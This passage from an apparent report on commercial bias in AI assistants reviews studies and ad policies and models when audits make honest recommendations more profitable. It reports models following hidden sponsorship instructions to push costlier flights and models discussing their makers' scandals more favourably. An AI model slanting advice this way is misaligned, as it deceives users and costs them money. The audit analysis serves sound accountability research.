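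A slanted answer can also cost the user money. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which hidden instructions told a model that a travel site had sponsorship deals with three airlines. A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, compared with $500 to $700 for a comparable one. Ten models with public weights recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models recommended it in 53%.

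When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, those rates fell to 1% and zero. Users therefore have an easy defence, provided the assistant lists all the options and prices truthfully. But they have little reason to use it unless they suspect a slant.

### Models that go easy on their makers

For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 damaging news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to have 21 of those companies' models discuss them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies', by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 times. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

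For xAI, the tilt was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favouring the company and always condemning the others. No usable model could come close to 1, so 0.15 is a larger tilt than it seems.

One of the most favourable replies concerned a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 advised changing nothing significant and called the delay a matter of service quality, not trust. That advice is reasonable by itself, and a reader could detect the slant only by comparing many of these replies with the model's replies about other companies.

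Finke and Casper do not know whether the developers intended this. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests one way it could happen by accident. Models in that study preferred the company behind whichever identity the researchers gave them, even when the identity was false or the company fictional. A developer might therefore create a slant just by telling a model who made it.

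The tilt also depends on the task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google.

Models also favour some brands over others. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek named their top-ranked brand or other favourite in 70% to 76% of responses. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models almost always chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but these brands lost their advantage once quality differed. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often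 left out large, established brands.

A model can pick up brand preferences like these from its training text, so they are not evidence of payment. But they make a paid slant harder to prove, because an assistant may keep recommending the same brand even when nobody has paid for the recommendation.

### Advertising in assistants in late 2026

Several major assistants now carry advertising. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users on the free and Go plans may see ads below an answer, labelled and separate from it. OpenAI chooses the ads based partly on relevance and partly on advertisers' bids. It says ads run on separate systems and do not influence answers, and that it keeps them away from conversations about health or politics.

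OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By late October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In September the company announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Users can tell that the agent serves the advertiser, but the labelled chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment still persuaded most people.

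Ads labeled "Sponsored" can appear within or alongside replies in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* reports that in the United States they now also appear after follow-up questions. An example in vc.ru's *Google начала тестировать рекламу в ИИ-режиме в поиске* shows the language app Duolingo, marked as an ad, inside the answer's list of apps.

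Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* reports that Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since 2024 and that Google has twice said it has no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot. Ad labels do not always stand out. In the same site's *Microsoft Bing Showing Ads At Top Of AI Mode Results*, a writer who covers search engines admits to overlooking Bing's labels at first.

These are open advertisements, not slanted answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that auctions ad space within the generated text itself. But companies can change their policies. In March, Google said there were no ads for people who connected their apps to AI Mode. By the autumn it had begun testing ads for these users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*.

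Commercial interests can also reach an answer through its sources. *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) cites a study in which 86% of answers used at least one page with a commercial disclosure, such as a notice that the site earns a fee from purchases. The chatbot's user almost never sees that notice. The fee goes to the website, not the AI company, so an auditor looking for a slant towards the AI company would have to separate it from any slant that comes from the sources.

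### Applying the checks

An assistant might secretly favour products that earn its maker a commission. Users can see labelled ads but not a slant in the answer itself, so slanted advice is a credence quality. Asking again helps little, because honest answers vary too. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked several AI services 117 real shopping questions three times each, and the recommended products often changed. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini, so a slant in ChatGPT's answers would often look like personal advice.

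A traveller overpays on the day she books, but the slant doesn't become widely known until somebody compares thousands of answers and convinces others of the result. Three years is a guess at how long that takes, and researchers who already suspect a slant could be much faster.

Tracing the harm is harder, because the traveller doesn't know what an honest assistant would have recommended and her higher fare has many possible explanations. If researchers found a pattern, the company could blame the training text, just as Merck could credit naproxen with preventing heart attacks. The calculation below assumes a 30% chance that anyone ever discovers the slant and ties it to the right company.

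The company controls the most direct evidence, including its hidden instructions, training records and contracts with advertisers. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers some access to data.

Most of the harm falls on users, who can leave, so reputation has a better chance of working here than with pollution. But each user loses little and may like the advice. A competitor with a better product also loses a sale, and slanted news can mislead people who never use the assistant.

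Salvi and colleagues offer a rough guide to how many would leave. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. This was a drop of roughly one in seven among those who had kept their book. Leaving a familiar assistant takes more effort than giving up a book, so the calculation assumes that the assistant loses a tenth of its business.

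Outsiders can test for slanted recommendations more easily than for most hidden dispositions, because questions copied from real shoppers are unlikely to look like a test. Suppose an honest assistant recommends a certain hotel chain in 20% of its answers and a slanted assistant recommends it in 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

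Finding an unslanted version of the assistant to compare with is harder. Finke and Casper were able to compare how a model treated its own maker with how it treated six other companies. To test for paid recommendations, researchers could compare answers from before and after a commission deal, if they knew its date. They could also compare answers from plans with and without ads, though the plans may run different models.

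They would also have to test the product that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and to its API, the connection that software developers use. On average, the two shared only 12% of the web domains they displayed.

### Putting numbers into the honesty condition

All the numbers here are illustrative. The assistant earns $100 million a year honestly, and slanting its recommendations would add $5 million. The discount rate *r* is 10%, the detection lag *T* is three years, the chance of tracing *q* is 0.3 and the share of business lost *s* is 0.1.

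A dollar lost in three years is worth e^(−0.3), or about 74 cents, today. Multiplying that by the 30% chance of discovery gives 0.222, so honesty pays only if

*m*/*g* ≥ (1 − 0.222) / (0.1 × 0.222) ≈ 35

The company's profit from honest recommendations is only 20 times its gain from slanting them, which is too little for the risk to its reputation to deter it. In today's money, the company expects to gain about $39 million from the slant and lose about $22 million in business.

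Now suppose an outside auditor tests the assistant after a year and has a 90% chance of exposing the slant. With *T* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the required ratio falls to about 2.3. The expected gain falls to $9 million and the expected loss rises to $81 million, so honesty is more profitable even though the share of customers who would leave has not changed.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

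| Change from the first case | Honest profit needed for each dollar of gain | Is $20 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35 | No |
| Discovery after one year instead of three | $27 | No |
| Immediate discovery, if it comes at all | $23 | No |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 10% | $26 | No |
| Half the business leaves instead of a tenth | $7 | Yes |
| 90% chance of tracing instead of 30% | $5 | Yes |
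| Yearly audit: one year and a 90% chance of tracing | $2.30 | Yes |

Most of the audit's benefit comes from the higher chance of tracing. With everything else as in the first case, honesty would be more profitable than slanting if the chance of tracing reached 45%, if 17.5% of the business left, or if the slant added less than 2.9% to profit.

If one customer in seven left, as the book experiment loosely suggests, the required ratio would be about 24.5, still slightly too high. A scandal might drive away many more. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that in 2025 Sam Altman said it would be "catastrophic" to let advertisers pay for a higher ranking. If half the customers left, reputation would be enough to make honesty more profitable than slanting, even without an audit. But few would leave if every rival slanted its answers too.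 Even with the audit, honesty is more profitable only if the company would lose at least a little over 1% of its business when discovered.

The 90% detection rate is optimistic, since Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor achieved only 35.5% through ordinary chat. If the first audit, after one year, had that chance of exposing the slant and later audits missed whatever it missed, the required ratio would be about 21, slightly too high. If each year's audit had an independent 35.5% chance, the ratio would fall to about 3. Repeating an imperfect audit every year can therefore work well, but only if auditors vary their methods enough to catch what they missed before.

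With slanted news, both the gain and the penalty are probably smaller. Suppose that softer answers about the company's own scandals add 0.5% to profit, and that the company would lose only 1% of its business if customers found out. Honest profit is then 200 times the gain from slanting. Without an audit, it would have to be 350 times the gain for honesty to be more profitable, so the company still does better by slanting. With the yearly audit and its 90% chance of exposure, the required ratio falls to 23, and honesty is easily more profitable.
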